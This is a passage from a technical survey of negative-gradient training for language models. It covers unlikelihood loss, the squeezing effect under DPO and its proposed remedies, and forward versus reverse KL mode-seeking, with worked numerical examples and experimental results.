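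They also penalised words that the model used more often than people do. The most common words make up 40% of human usage but had made up 49.1% of the model's. With the strongest penalty, at α = 1,000, this fell to 39.9%. Most of the difference went to moderately common words, which rose from 28.2% to 33.9%, above the human rate of 30%. The rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, well short of the human rate of 10%. One would expect this if unpenalised words gain roughly in proportion to the probability they already have. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4, and the replies shared fewer words with human ones.

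Contradictions were a harder test, because a sentence that is contradictory in one conversation can be fine in another. Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory, trained on the consistent ones in the ordinary way, and applied unlikelihood to every token of the contradictory ones. Before unlikelihood training, the model assigned contradictions a higher probability than many acceptable replies. The table gives the perplexities of different kinds of reply.

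| Reply | Likelihood training | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the previous sentence, from a real dialogue | 8.54 | 9.1 |
| Follows from the previous sentence, paired by annotation | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 |

Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when a speaker had said they didn't like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when a speaker had said they did. The model had therefore not simply learned to avoid certain words.

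Unlikelihood training also suppressed some valid sentences. Perplexity rose by about half on sentences that followed logically but had been paired through annotators' labels rather than taken from a real conversation, which Li and colleagues describe as noisier examples. In a second, more realistic test with full dialogues, perplexity on such sentences fell slightly, from 23.3 to 21.5. Perplexity on contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, a smaller benefit than in the first test.

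Penalising fewer tokens is one way to limit the damage. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked on the same problem of recited passages in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*. They found that almost half the words in human replies also occur in the passage the speaker is using, so penalising all of the passage's words would suppress words a good reply needs. At each position they penalised only the passage word to which the model gave the highest probability. This worked better than choosing words at random or in proportion to their probability.

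### Scoring whole texts

All these methods require someone to decide which tokens to penalize. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, tried to avoid this with reinforcement learning. Their reward for a continuation was 1 minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. They subtracted the batch's average reward from each reward, so a continuation with more repetition than average received a negative gradient on all its tokens, including those that weren't repeats.

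Alternating these updates with likelihood and unlikelihood updates on GPT-2 reduced repetition under greedy decoding. In the small model, repetition fell from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to as low as 0.5%, with nearly the same perplexity (19.44 and 19.50). In the medium model, it fell from 2.4% to between 1.1% and 1.3%. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the methods were practically indistinguishable, with repetition at 0.6% to 0.9%.

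The whole-text reward had few visible side effects, but the training method was hard to modify. PPO made perplexity unstable, and rewards for individual tokens didn't work, even though they pinpoint the repeated phrases more precisely. Lagutin and colleagues suggested using the same method against toxicity or bias, where a classifier can score a text but cannot easily identify which tokens to penalise.

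Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested unlikelihood on such faults from the start of pretraining. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of Python code for violations of a style guide. They applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of text that scored badly and the ordinary loss to the rest.

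Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity, and of all the methods it held up best when another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic text. But it helped only slightly on personal information and code style, and on personal information it held up worst against the same kind of search. The odds weight may be part of the reason, because a particular name or phone number is usually improbable, so the penalty on it is weak from the start. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

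The side effects varied too. The model trained against toxicity did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, while the one trained against personal information did as well as a model with ordinary training. On programming problems, unlikelihood had the lowest scores of any method. It also slightly increased word repetition within texts, the fault that the loss was invented to fix. Korbak and colleagues preferred conditional training, which has no negative gradient. It labels each sentence as good or bad during training and then asks the model for good ones. This method reduced average toxicity by about 90% and mostly matched ordinary training on the language tasks.

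### Is the penalty necessary?

A simpler way to keep a model from learning to write something is to leave that text out of the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared this with unlikelihood training. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents with toxic content. Both versions of the model could read the toxic sentences as context for later text, but one was trained with no loss on those sentences and the other with an unlikelihood loss.

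Both versions learned to recognise toxicity without writing much of it. But on unseen, harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with no loss applied to toxic sentences. General text showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty had moved the model away from text that resembles Reddit, even when it is harmless. Unlikelihood was also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. Performance fell slightly when they extended it to sentences that were only possibly toxic, so they applied it only to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99.

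They found a similar pattern with names. They fine-tuned the model on facts about fictional authors and tried to stop it from writing the authors' names. With ordinary training, 34.3% of answers contained a name. Leaving names out of the loss reduced this to 4.1%, and penalising them reduced it to 1.5%, so the negative gradient added only a little to the reduction. Both methods lowered the share of fully correct answers by similar amounts, from 28.2% with ordinary training to 20.8% and 22.3% respectively.

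This comparison applies to text that a model has not yet learned. Leaving text out of the loss cannot remove a behavior the model has already learned, and most recent uses of unlikelihood concern such behaviors.

### Narrower penalties in 2026

Recent methods penalise tokens much more selectively. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* trains a model to translate sentences into a formal language. At each position, a program checks the model's 32 most probable next tokens and penalises those that the grammar rules out. These tokens are always wrong at that position, so the method doesn't penalise words that ought to repeat. *Pivot-SD* penalises only selected "pivot" tokens in failed solutions, because a solution with a wrong answer often contains valid syntax and correct algebra.

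Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, used unlikelihood to improve mathematical reasoning. The model first solves a problem normally. Given the problem and its own solution, it then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly, such as one to be careless. The training program compares the probability of each token in the solution with and without the instruction. It penalizes only the tokens that the instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase.

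Pei and colleagues also changed the loss, because ordinary unlikelihood gives the largest gradients to near-certain tokens, which are often punctuation or spaces. They passed the loss through a sigmoid, which turns -log(1 - p) into 1/(2 - p). For a token with probability 0.99, this reduces the size of the gradient on its logit from 0.99 to about 0.01, before weighting by the instruction's effect. The gradient is largest at a probability of two-thirds, where it is 0.125. They also added a term based on the KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point.

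Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.5 for the 4-billion model and 6.0 for the 8-billion model. Without the KL term, training of the 4-billion model collapsed after about 120 steps, so the narrower choice of tokens and the softer loss could not keep training stable on their own.

It's also unclear how much the gains depend on identifying bad reasoning. Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles and got results competitive with those of the full method. The random penalties that Welleck and colleagues tried also improved the model without targeting an identified fault.

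## Where the removed probability goes: the squeezing effect

Gradient ascent and DPO can both push down hard on outputs that the model would almost never produce. Ren and Sutherland showed that pushing down such an output also makes nearly every other output less likely, and the lost probability moves to the output that was already most likely. They named this the squeezing effect.

### A worked example

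Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A to D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 lowers the penalised token's logit by one minus its probability and raises each other logit by that token's own probability. The table shows the effect of penalising D and the effect of penalising A instead.

| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
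|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising D lowered its probability by only about 0.008, but A's probability rose by 0.083. The other 0.075 came from B and C, which were not penalised. Their logits rose by 0.30 and 0.09, which multiplied their exponentials by 1.35 and 1.09. But A's logit rose by 0.60, which multiplied its exponential by 1.82, and A made up so much of the sum of all four exponentials that the sum grew by a factor of 1.60. The exponentials of B and C grew by less than the sum did, so their probabilities fell.

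Penalising A has a much more intuitive result, because all the other tokens gain probability. A's exponential shrinks by a third, which reduces the sum that every token's exponential is divided by.

For small steps, a simple rule separates the two cases. When the step penalises token k, the average logit change that a token must beat to gain probability is Σ_j p_j² - p_k, so any other token i gains only if

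p_i > Σ_j p_j² - p_k

The sum of squares here is 0.458. If D is the penalised token, the threshold is 0.448, and only A is above it. If A is the penalised token, the threshold is -0.142, so every other token is above it. The threshold is highest when the penalised token is rare and a few tokens hold most of the probability, because that concentration makes the sum of squares large.

The unlikelihood loss would move these probabilities in the same direction, but its weight on D is only about 0.01, so A would rise from 0.600 to 0.601. Squeezing becomes a problem only when the penalty on a rare output stays strong.

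### What the theory guarantees

Ren and Sutherland analysed the effect in multiclass logistic regression, a classifier that computes its logits from a fixed set of features through one layer of adjustable weights. They proved that a penalty has two effects in this setting, whatever the size of the step:

- The penalised output becomes less likely.
- The most likely of the other outputs becomes more likely.

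The favourite's probability has to increase because only the penalised output's logit falls, and the favourite's logit rises at least as much as any other. Its exponential therefore grows by at least as large a factor as every other term in the softmax sum. They also proved that if all outputs start equally likely, the unpenalised ones gain equally.

Their other claims are trends, which they support with approximate arguments and simulations. Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it. More outputs lose probability when the distribution is more peaked, and the squeezing is worse when the penalised output is rarer. The small-step rule explains why these trends usually hold, and also why the most likely output may not be the only one to gain. For example, if the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35, 0.24 and 0.01, a step of size 1 against the last token raises the first to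 0.426 and the second to 0.354.

In Ren and Sutherland's simulations with 50 classes, penalising one class spread its probability evenly over the rest when all of them started at about 0.02. They then started from a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and the others were not. Penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, greatly increased the probability of class 11 and reduced that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes. A language model's distribution covers tens of thousands of tokens, usually with most of the probability on a few.

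### How one update reaches another response

Logistic regression leaves out the effect of a penalty in one context on predictions in others. Ren and Sutherland's formula for this effect multiplies together the three factors from their SFT analysis. After one training step on text u, the predictions for another text, o, change as follows:

Δ log π(o) ≈ -η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

Here η is the learning rate, and the approximation is good when the step is small. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the three factors the normalisation, the similarity and the prediction gap, and compares their combined effect to a force on an object.

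- G, the prediction gap or residual, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits for u. For the ordinary loss it is the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token. Training the model to produce D in the example gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, -0.99), and a penalty on D reverses all the signs.
- K, the similarity, measures how much a push on each logit for u moves each logit for o through the shared weights. It is the product of the two sets of logit gradients, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when the network processes the two texts similarly.
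- A, the normalisation, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each one, which is the comparison that made B and C lose probability.

If the two texts are the same and the features are fixed, K only multiplies the push by the squared length of the feature vector. The "step of size 1" in the worked example is therefore the learning rate times that squared length, so a longer feature vector amplifies squeezing just as a larger learning rate does.

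For whole responses, the formula adds up the influence of every token in the training response on each token in the observed one. DPO trains on two responses at once, so its update has two parts:

Δ log π(o) ≈ -η A(o) [ K(o, u⁺) G⁺ - K(o, u⁻) G⁻ ]

where the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and dispreferred responses, and both residuals include DPO's weight. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model has seen exactly the same text before both. The similarity terms are equal there, and the pushes on all the other tokens' logits cancel. Only the logits of the preferred and dispreferred tokens receive a direct push, in opposite directions. After that token, the contexts differ, so the upward push no longer cancels the side effects of the downward one. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but they left the exact interaction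 to future work.

The argument also assumes that training on one text keeps roughly the same relative influence on other texts throughout fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for a small network that classifies digits. For language models, K takes too much computation to calculate, so they estimated a lower bound from the observed changes in probability and found that the bound was fairly stable.

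### What DPO did to small language models

To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public datasets. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 training prompts, they tracked the same kinds of response as in their SFT experiments, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

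The differences in how quickly these responses lost probability fit the similarity term. Dispreferred responses lost probability faster than their rephrasings, which training did not penalise directly. Preferred responses lost it more slowly than their rephrasings, which training did not reinforce directly. Rephrasings of preferred responses also lost it more slowly than rephrasings of dispreferred ones.

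The probabilities of all the responses fell, although in some models those of the preferred responses rose briefly first. The margin between preferred and dispreferred responses kept growing, so training was going well by DPO's own measure. Even unrelated sentences became less likely, and much faster than they had under SFT at a similar learning rate. Similarity to the penalised response could hardly explain such a fast drop.

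At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland then gave the model the correct earlier tokens and recorded the log-probability of its top-ranked next token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from -113 to -63 over eight epochs (passes through the data), a bigger rise than SFT had produced for the answers it was training on.

This explains where the probability went only at the level of individual tokens. The tracked responses were so improbable as whole texts that their decline freed almost no probability. At each position, though, their tokens could hold a substantial share of the probability, and that share moved to the most likely token. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible sentence together, because each is predicted from the preceding text of the preferred response rather than from the other most likely tokens.

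A rise in the favourites' probability does not by itself establish the mechanism, because a model can become more confident for other reasons. Two further results strengthen the case. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for longer before DPO, the probabilities of all the tracked responses fell faster during DPO. The theory predicts this, because longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and eventually makes dispreferred responses less likely. The second result comes from their attempt to prevent squeezing.

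### Training on the bad answers first

If squeezing is worst for unlikely outputs, one remedy is to make those outputs likelier before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, then ordinary DPO. Training on dispreferred responses can make sense because many of them are reasonable answers that someone liked less.

The probabilities changed as the theory predicted. When DPO began, the favourites' log-likelihood dropped sharply instead of rising, because the dispreferred responses were now among the likely outputs. The log-likelihood of other responses also fell more slowly than in the usual pipeline.

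To compare answer quality, they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model both ways and had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku judge answers to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected, but better after it. The advantage after DPO was much smaller with Claude as the judge than with GPT-3.5. The new pipeline also doubled the number of SFT examples, so reduced squeezing may not account for the whole gain.

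The comparison left out degenerate answers, such as those that keep repeating the same phrase. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes these more common. As the model puts more probability on the most likely next token, sampling becomes more like greedy decoding, which is prone to repetition. Welleck and colleagues developed the unlikelihood loss to stop this kind of repetition, so a penalty with a different weight may bring back the repetition that unlikelihood training removed. Ren and Sutherland saw degenerate answers from both pipelines and found them less common after training on both responses, but did not report how often they occurred.

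### Why on-policy penalties do less harm

A response that the model has just sampled consists mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability. Penalising such a response is therefore more like penalising A than D in the worked example, and the probability it loses spreads over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this partly explains why on-policy DPO tends to outperform off-policy DPO. They didn't track probabilities during on-policy DPO, because its training responses keep changing, so this part of their account rests on the theory and on other researchers' performance comparisons.

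The protection also depends on taking new samples. The next table continues the worked example with three penalties on A in a row, each with a step of size 1.

| Steps against A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.643 | 0.112 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.833 | 0.085 | 0.007 |

After one step, all the alternatives to A have gained probability. By the third step, A has become unlikely, B is the most likely, and C and D have fallen below their starting probabilities. Repeated training on old samples can therefore cause squeezing even if the model originally generated them.

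### Turning the penalty down

Another remedy is to weaken the penalty once a response becomes unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the dispreferred response's part of the DPO margin by a gate

g = σ(α(s - τ))

where s measures how likely the response currently is, τ is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the gate closes. In one version, s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The other uses the tenth percentile, which can detect a few very unlikely tokens that the average hides.

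They first repeated Ren and Sutherland's simulations in logistic regression. These covered an upward step, penalties on a flat distribution, on a likely class and on an unlikely class, and a version with 1,000 classes. They report the same pattern and say that the gate preserves more of the distribution's spread. This is weak support for the size of the effect, because the largest change they report for the unlikely class without the gate is only about three in a million.

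Their language-model results are more informative. The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, measured from the model after SFT.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | -11.90 | -27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | -12.20 | -20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | -0.95 | -7.82 |
| DPO with the average-based gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | -1.42 |
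| DPO with the percentile-based gate | +8.90 | +1.30 | -3.86 |

Under plain DPO, the log-likelihood of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85 while everything else in the table fell, as in the earlier experiments. Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the damage to unrelated responses, but preferred responses still fell. IPO, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a fixed target, avoided most of the damage without a gate. DPO-Shift, which weakens the dispreferred term by the same factor for every pair, hardly helped, and the log-likelihood of preferred responses still fell by 10.60.

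It's unclear how much of the gate's benefit comes from weaker penalties. The gate also shrinks the margin by scaling down the dispreferred response's part of it, so DPO's weight fades later and the preferred response keeps getting a strong upward push. Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge this second mechanism, which can be the larger one. With their settings, the percentile-based gate never falls below 0.44. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response's log-likelihood is unchanged, and the dispreferred one's has fallen by 50. Plain DPO then gives both responses a weight of 0.0007. With the gate at 0.44, the preferred response gets about 0.010 and the dispreferred one about 0.0044. The penalty is stronger than under plain DPO, but the upward push is more than twice as strong as the penalty.

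Mouiche and Bahi also tested larger models. With plain DPO on Anthropic-HH, preferred responses fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone does not determine how far they fall. The drop in LLaMA-7B may be small because training barely changed the model. Its dispreferred responses fell by only 0.88, giving a margin of less than 1, compared with more than 14 in Pythia-410M. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence that the problem persists at 7 billion parameters, although preferred responses can also fall for reasons other than squeezing, such as their similarity to the dispreferred responses.

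The gate raised the likelihood of preferred responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Automated judges preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But these comparisons used the same 30 prompts, too few to say much about how the answers improved.

### Easy negatives in a 72-billion-parameter model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, had already used nearly the same gate on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they fine-tuned to write better image captions. They attribute unstable training to "easy negatives", wrong captions to which the model already assigns very low probability. These contribute little to the DPO loss but can still produce substantial gradients. Their "cooling weight" reduces the dispreferred response's part of the margin when its average log-probability per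 token is low.

To measure the effect, they trained the same starting model on 10,000 simple captioning examples with and without the cooling weight, then examined its predictions on 1,000 other examples. In the cases they show, plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, while the version with the cooling weight put 50–60% there. Plain DPO also made the model overconfident, raising its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.12 to 0.25. With the cooling weight, the error stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

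This is the best evidence here that DPO can concentrate probability in a large model, and that weakening penalties on unlikely responses reduces the concentration. It does not isolate squeezing as the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary SFT, which has no negative gradient, also made the model's predictions more concentrated, and they call this the "squeezing effect" too.

In their ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, the cooling weight contributed less than their summary implies. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human ones. Replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowered the score to 141.5. Removing the special SFT stage before DPO lowered it to 137.6, and training on the easiest negatives lowered it to 137.4.

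It is unclear why the special SFT stage helps. Zhang and colleagues say it stops the model from making wrong captions too unlikely, which would resemble Ren and Sutherland's remedy of training on both responses. But the formula Zhang and colleagues give adds to the loss when wrong captions are too likely, so it is a penalty with a limit and would push in the opposite direction from that remedy.

### The curvature account

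Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, explain squeezing in terms of curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move in a given direction. They study the same logistic-regression setting as Ren and Sutherland. For a small penalty step, they show that the residual changes approximately as follows:

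G_new ≈ G + s H G

where G is the residual of the ordinary loss on the penalised token, s is the size of the step, and H is the matrix of curvatures, with entries p_i(1 - p_i) on the diagonal and -p_i p_j elsewhere. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus. It shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions of highest curvature, whereas a penalty makes it grow fastest in those directions.

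In the worked example, the direction of highest curvature mostly shifts probability between A and B, with a curvature of about 0.41. The direction that mostly affects D has a curvature of about 0.01. A penalty on D therefore changes the balance between A and B much more than it changes D. For a step of size 1, the formula predicts changes of +0.091, -0.044, -0.032 and -0.014 for the four tokens, close to the exact changes of +0.083, -0.047, -0.028 and -0.008. The curvature explanation is better seen as another description of the same softmax arithmetic, one that suggests a different remedy, than as a rival cause.

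That remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Luo and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps and with the right sign for the initial move, SAM raises the favourite's probability less than ordinary gradient steps do. Under further conditions, the penalised output's probability also falls more slowly. In a toy problem with three classes, the wrong sign made squeezing worse.

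Applying SAM to a whole language model nearly doubles the computation, so the researchers perturbed only the output layer's weights, which added 2–3% to training time. In both GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM made preferred responses more likely than they were under ordinary DPO, slowed the drop in probability of dispreferred responses, and kept the model's most confident responses from gaining probability.

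Answer quality also improved slightly. On a summarisation task, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the model before DPO rose from 84.2% to 89.6%. Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. The improvement depended on keeping the initial move small. The largest move tested on Pythia-2.8B reduced the summarisation win rate to 81.6%.

For Mistral-7B, Luo and colleagues reported losses, accuracy and curvature, but not the probability of the model's most probable responses. SAM often helps models generalise in ordinary supervised training, which has no negative gradient, so its gain on Mistral-7B may have little to do with squeezing.

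## What mode-seeking means, and whether the label fits

Squeezing concentrates a model's probability on the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland treat this as a fault, but Tajwar and colleagues had earlier described a related tendency as an advantage. They argue that negative gradients help because they are "mode-seeking", meaning that they quickly gather probability on some of the good outputs instead of spreading it over all of them. A mode is a peak in a distribution. The term "mode-seeking" is older than language models, and its textbook meaning differs from theirs.

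### The two directions of KL divergence

Let q be the target distribution that training is meant to reach, and p the model's current distribution. The KL divergence between them has two versions, depending on the order:

- Forward KL: D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )
- Reverse KL: D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the target. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in ordinary training on text, it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it is large when the model often produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. A model can leave out a good answer entirely and still have a low reverse KL.

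Suppose a question has two good answers and a bad one, with target probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Suppose also that the model can take only two forms, one narrow and one broad.

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Minimising forward KL selects the broad form, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. Minimising reverse KL selects the narrow form, which almost never gives the bad answer but also almost never gives one of the good ones. This is the textbook sense in which forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves an exact version. If the target is a mixture of separate components and the model can match only one of them, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that component's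 weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.51 and 0.92, so minimising reverse KL selects the heavier component, regardless of how good the other one is.

The choice arises only because the model is too simple to match the target. If the model could represent the target exactly, the same distribution would bring both divergences to zero.

### A claim about the path

Tajwar and colleagues accept that minimising forward or reverse KL leads to the same distribution if the model is flexible enough to match the target. But they argue that such a model passes through more concentrated distributions during training when it minimises reverse KL. This matters because developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) likewise cites earlier work suggesting that the two directions differ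 mainly early in training.

To apply this idea to fine-tuning methods, Tajwar and colleagues argue from three premises:

- On-policy reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL divergence, so it is mode-seeking.
- Contrastive losses such as DPO and IPO, which compare a preferred response with a dispreferred one, do not minimise reverse KL. But they move the probability they free mainly to the model's current mode, so they behave in a mode-seeking way too.
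- Supervised methods that raise the likelihood of responses in a fixed dataset minimise a forward KL divergence, so they are mode-covering.

The premise about reinforcement learning follows from a short calculation. The usual goal is to maximise the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Define a target by reweighting the reference model according to reward:

q(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

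where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log Z + β log( q(y)/π_ref(y) ). Put this into the goal, and the reference model cancels out:

average reward - β D_KL(p ‖ π_ref) = β log Z - β D_KL(p ‖ q)

Since Z doesn't depend on the model, maximising the left side is the same as minimising the reverse KL to q. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same exponential form in statistical physics and older reinforcement learning, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

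The calculation assumes that the model writes the whole output. An agent that uses tools with random results may be unable to match q, because the tools produce part of the output. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. With β = 1, q gives success a probability of 73%, but no model can change the coin's 50% odds.

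Tajwar and colleagues also count some methods without a negative gradient as mode-seeking. In their scheme, a method can qualify through either on-policy sampling or a negative gradient. On-policy best-of-N and on-policy RWR only raise likelihoods, but they qualify because they train on fresh samples. In their proof, Tajwar and colleagues state, without deriving it, that these methods optimise the same goal as reinforcement learning.

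When a supervised method samples responses from the reference model and weights each one by F(y), maximising the weighted log-likelihood minimises the forward KL to a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)F(y). If F(y) is exp(r(y)/β), as in RWR, that distribution is q again. Other methods have other targets. For example, if half of the reference model's answers are good and best-of-N picks the best of four, about 94% of the answers it trains on are good, so a method that covers this whole target still leaves out most of the bad answers.

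### What one training step does

To compare the two divergences, Tajwar and colleagues study a model with a separate adjustable logit for every output. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the log-probability of output x by

- Forward KL: η [ q(x) - p(x) ] + constant
- Reverse KL: η p(x) [ log( q(x)/p(x) ) + D_KL(p ‖ q) ] + constant

The constants keep the probabilities summing to one. Under forward KL, the push on an output depends on the gap between its target and its current probability, p(x). Under reverse KL, the push is also multiplied by p(x), so a very unlikely output's probability barely changes even if its target is high. In on-policy training, this multiplier is how often the model samples the output.

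This example has two equally good outputs and a bad one. Their current probabilities are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88, and their targets are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The table shows the results for both divergences with steps of size 1. The ratio is the first good output's probability divided by the second's.

| Steps | Forward KL | Ratio | Reverse KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100, 0.020, 0.880 | 5.0 | 0.100, 0.020, 0.880 | 5.0 |
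| 1 | 0.246, 0.053, 0.700 | 4.6 | 0.186, 0.030, 0.784 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.394, 0.104, 0.502 | 3.8 | 0.366, 0.043, 0.590 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.477, 0.227, 0.296 | 2.1 | 0.667, 0.061, 0.273 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.436, 0.420, 0.144 | 1.0 | 0.590, 0.227, 0.183 | 2.6 |

After four steps, reverse KL has moved slightly more probability off the bad output than forward KL has. But it has put 0.67 on the first good output, well above its target, and only 0.06 on the second. Later steps slowly correct the imbalance. A developer who stopped at step four would have a fairly accurate model that produced the first good output eleven times as often as the second. This is what Tajwar and colleagues mean by mode-seeking.

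They summarise their theorem by saying that reverse KL changes probabilities "more aggressively". The first step in the table does not fit that summary, because forward KL takes 0.18 from the bad output and reverse KL only about 0.10. The theorem itself is narrower. It compares how far a step changes the ratio between two outputs, and it covers three situations:

- Both outputs are equally likely now, but one has a higher target. Reverse KL separates them faster, if their current probability is high enough.
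- Both have the same target and are well below it, but one is more likely now. Reverse KL favours the likelier one more than forward KL does, as in the table.
- Both have the same target and are well above it, but one is more likely now. Reverse KL brings the likelier one down faster relative to the other. If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, both targets are 0.05, and a third output has the rest, a step of size 1 lowers the log of their ratio by 0.34 under reverse KL and 0.20 under forward KL.

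The condition on equally likely outputs is important. Dividing the reverse-KL effect by the forward-KL effect gives p/c, where p is the outputs' current probability and

c = (q_1 - q_2) / (log q_1 - log q_2)

is a value between their two targets. With targets of 0.3 and 0.1, c is 0.18. If both outputs now have a probability of 0.2, reverse KL separates them about 10% faster than forward KL. If both have a probability of 0.02, it separates them nine times more slowly.

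Tajwar and colleagues' practical advice is that on-policy sampling and negative gradients help most when the reference model rarely gives the best answers. This part of the theorem doesn't explain that advice and is in some tension with it, because the multiplier p(x) is small for those answers. Their experiments may still support the advice.

### Do contrastive losses seek modes?

Since DPO and IPO don't minimise reverse KL, the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Tajwar and colleagues rely on a separate lemma about the margin, the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods and c_2 for the weight on the penalty. Adding the penalty to a small training step increases the margin by an extra

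η c_2 ( ‖g_l‖² - g_w · g_l )

The dot product g_w · g_l is positive when raising the likelihood of one response also raises that of the other. The extra term is negative only if the two gradients are strongly aligned. The average of g_l over the model's own samples is zero, so the dot product also averages to zero, while the squared length ‖g_l‖² has a positive average. At least one possible dispreferred response must therefore make the extra term zero or greater. The lemma shows only that for any model there is *some* dataset for which the penalty doesn't slow the growth of the margin, and a given preference dataset may not be one of them.

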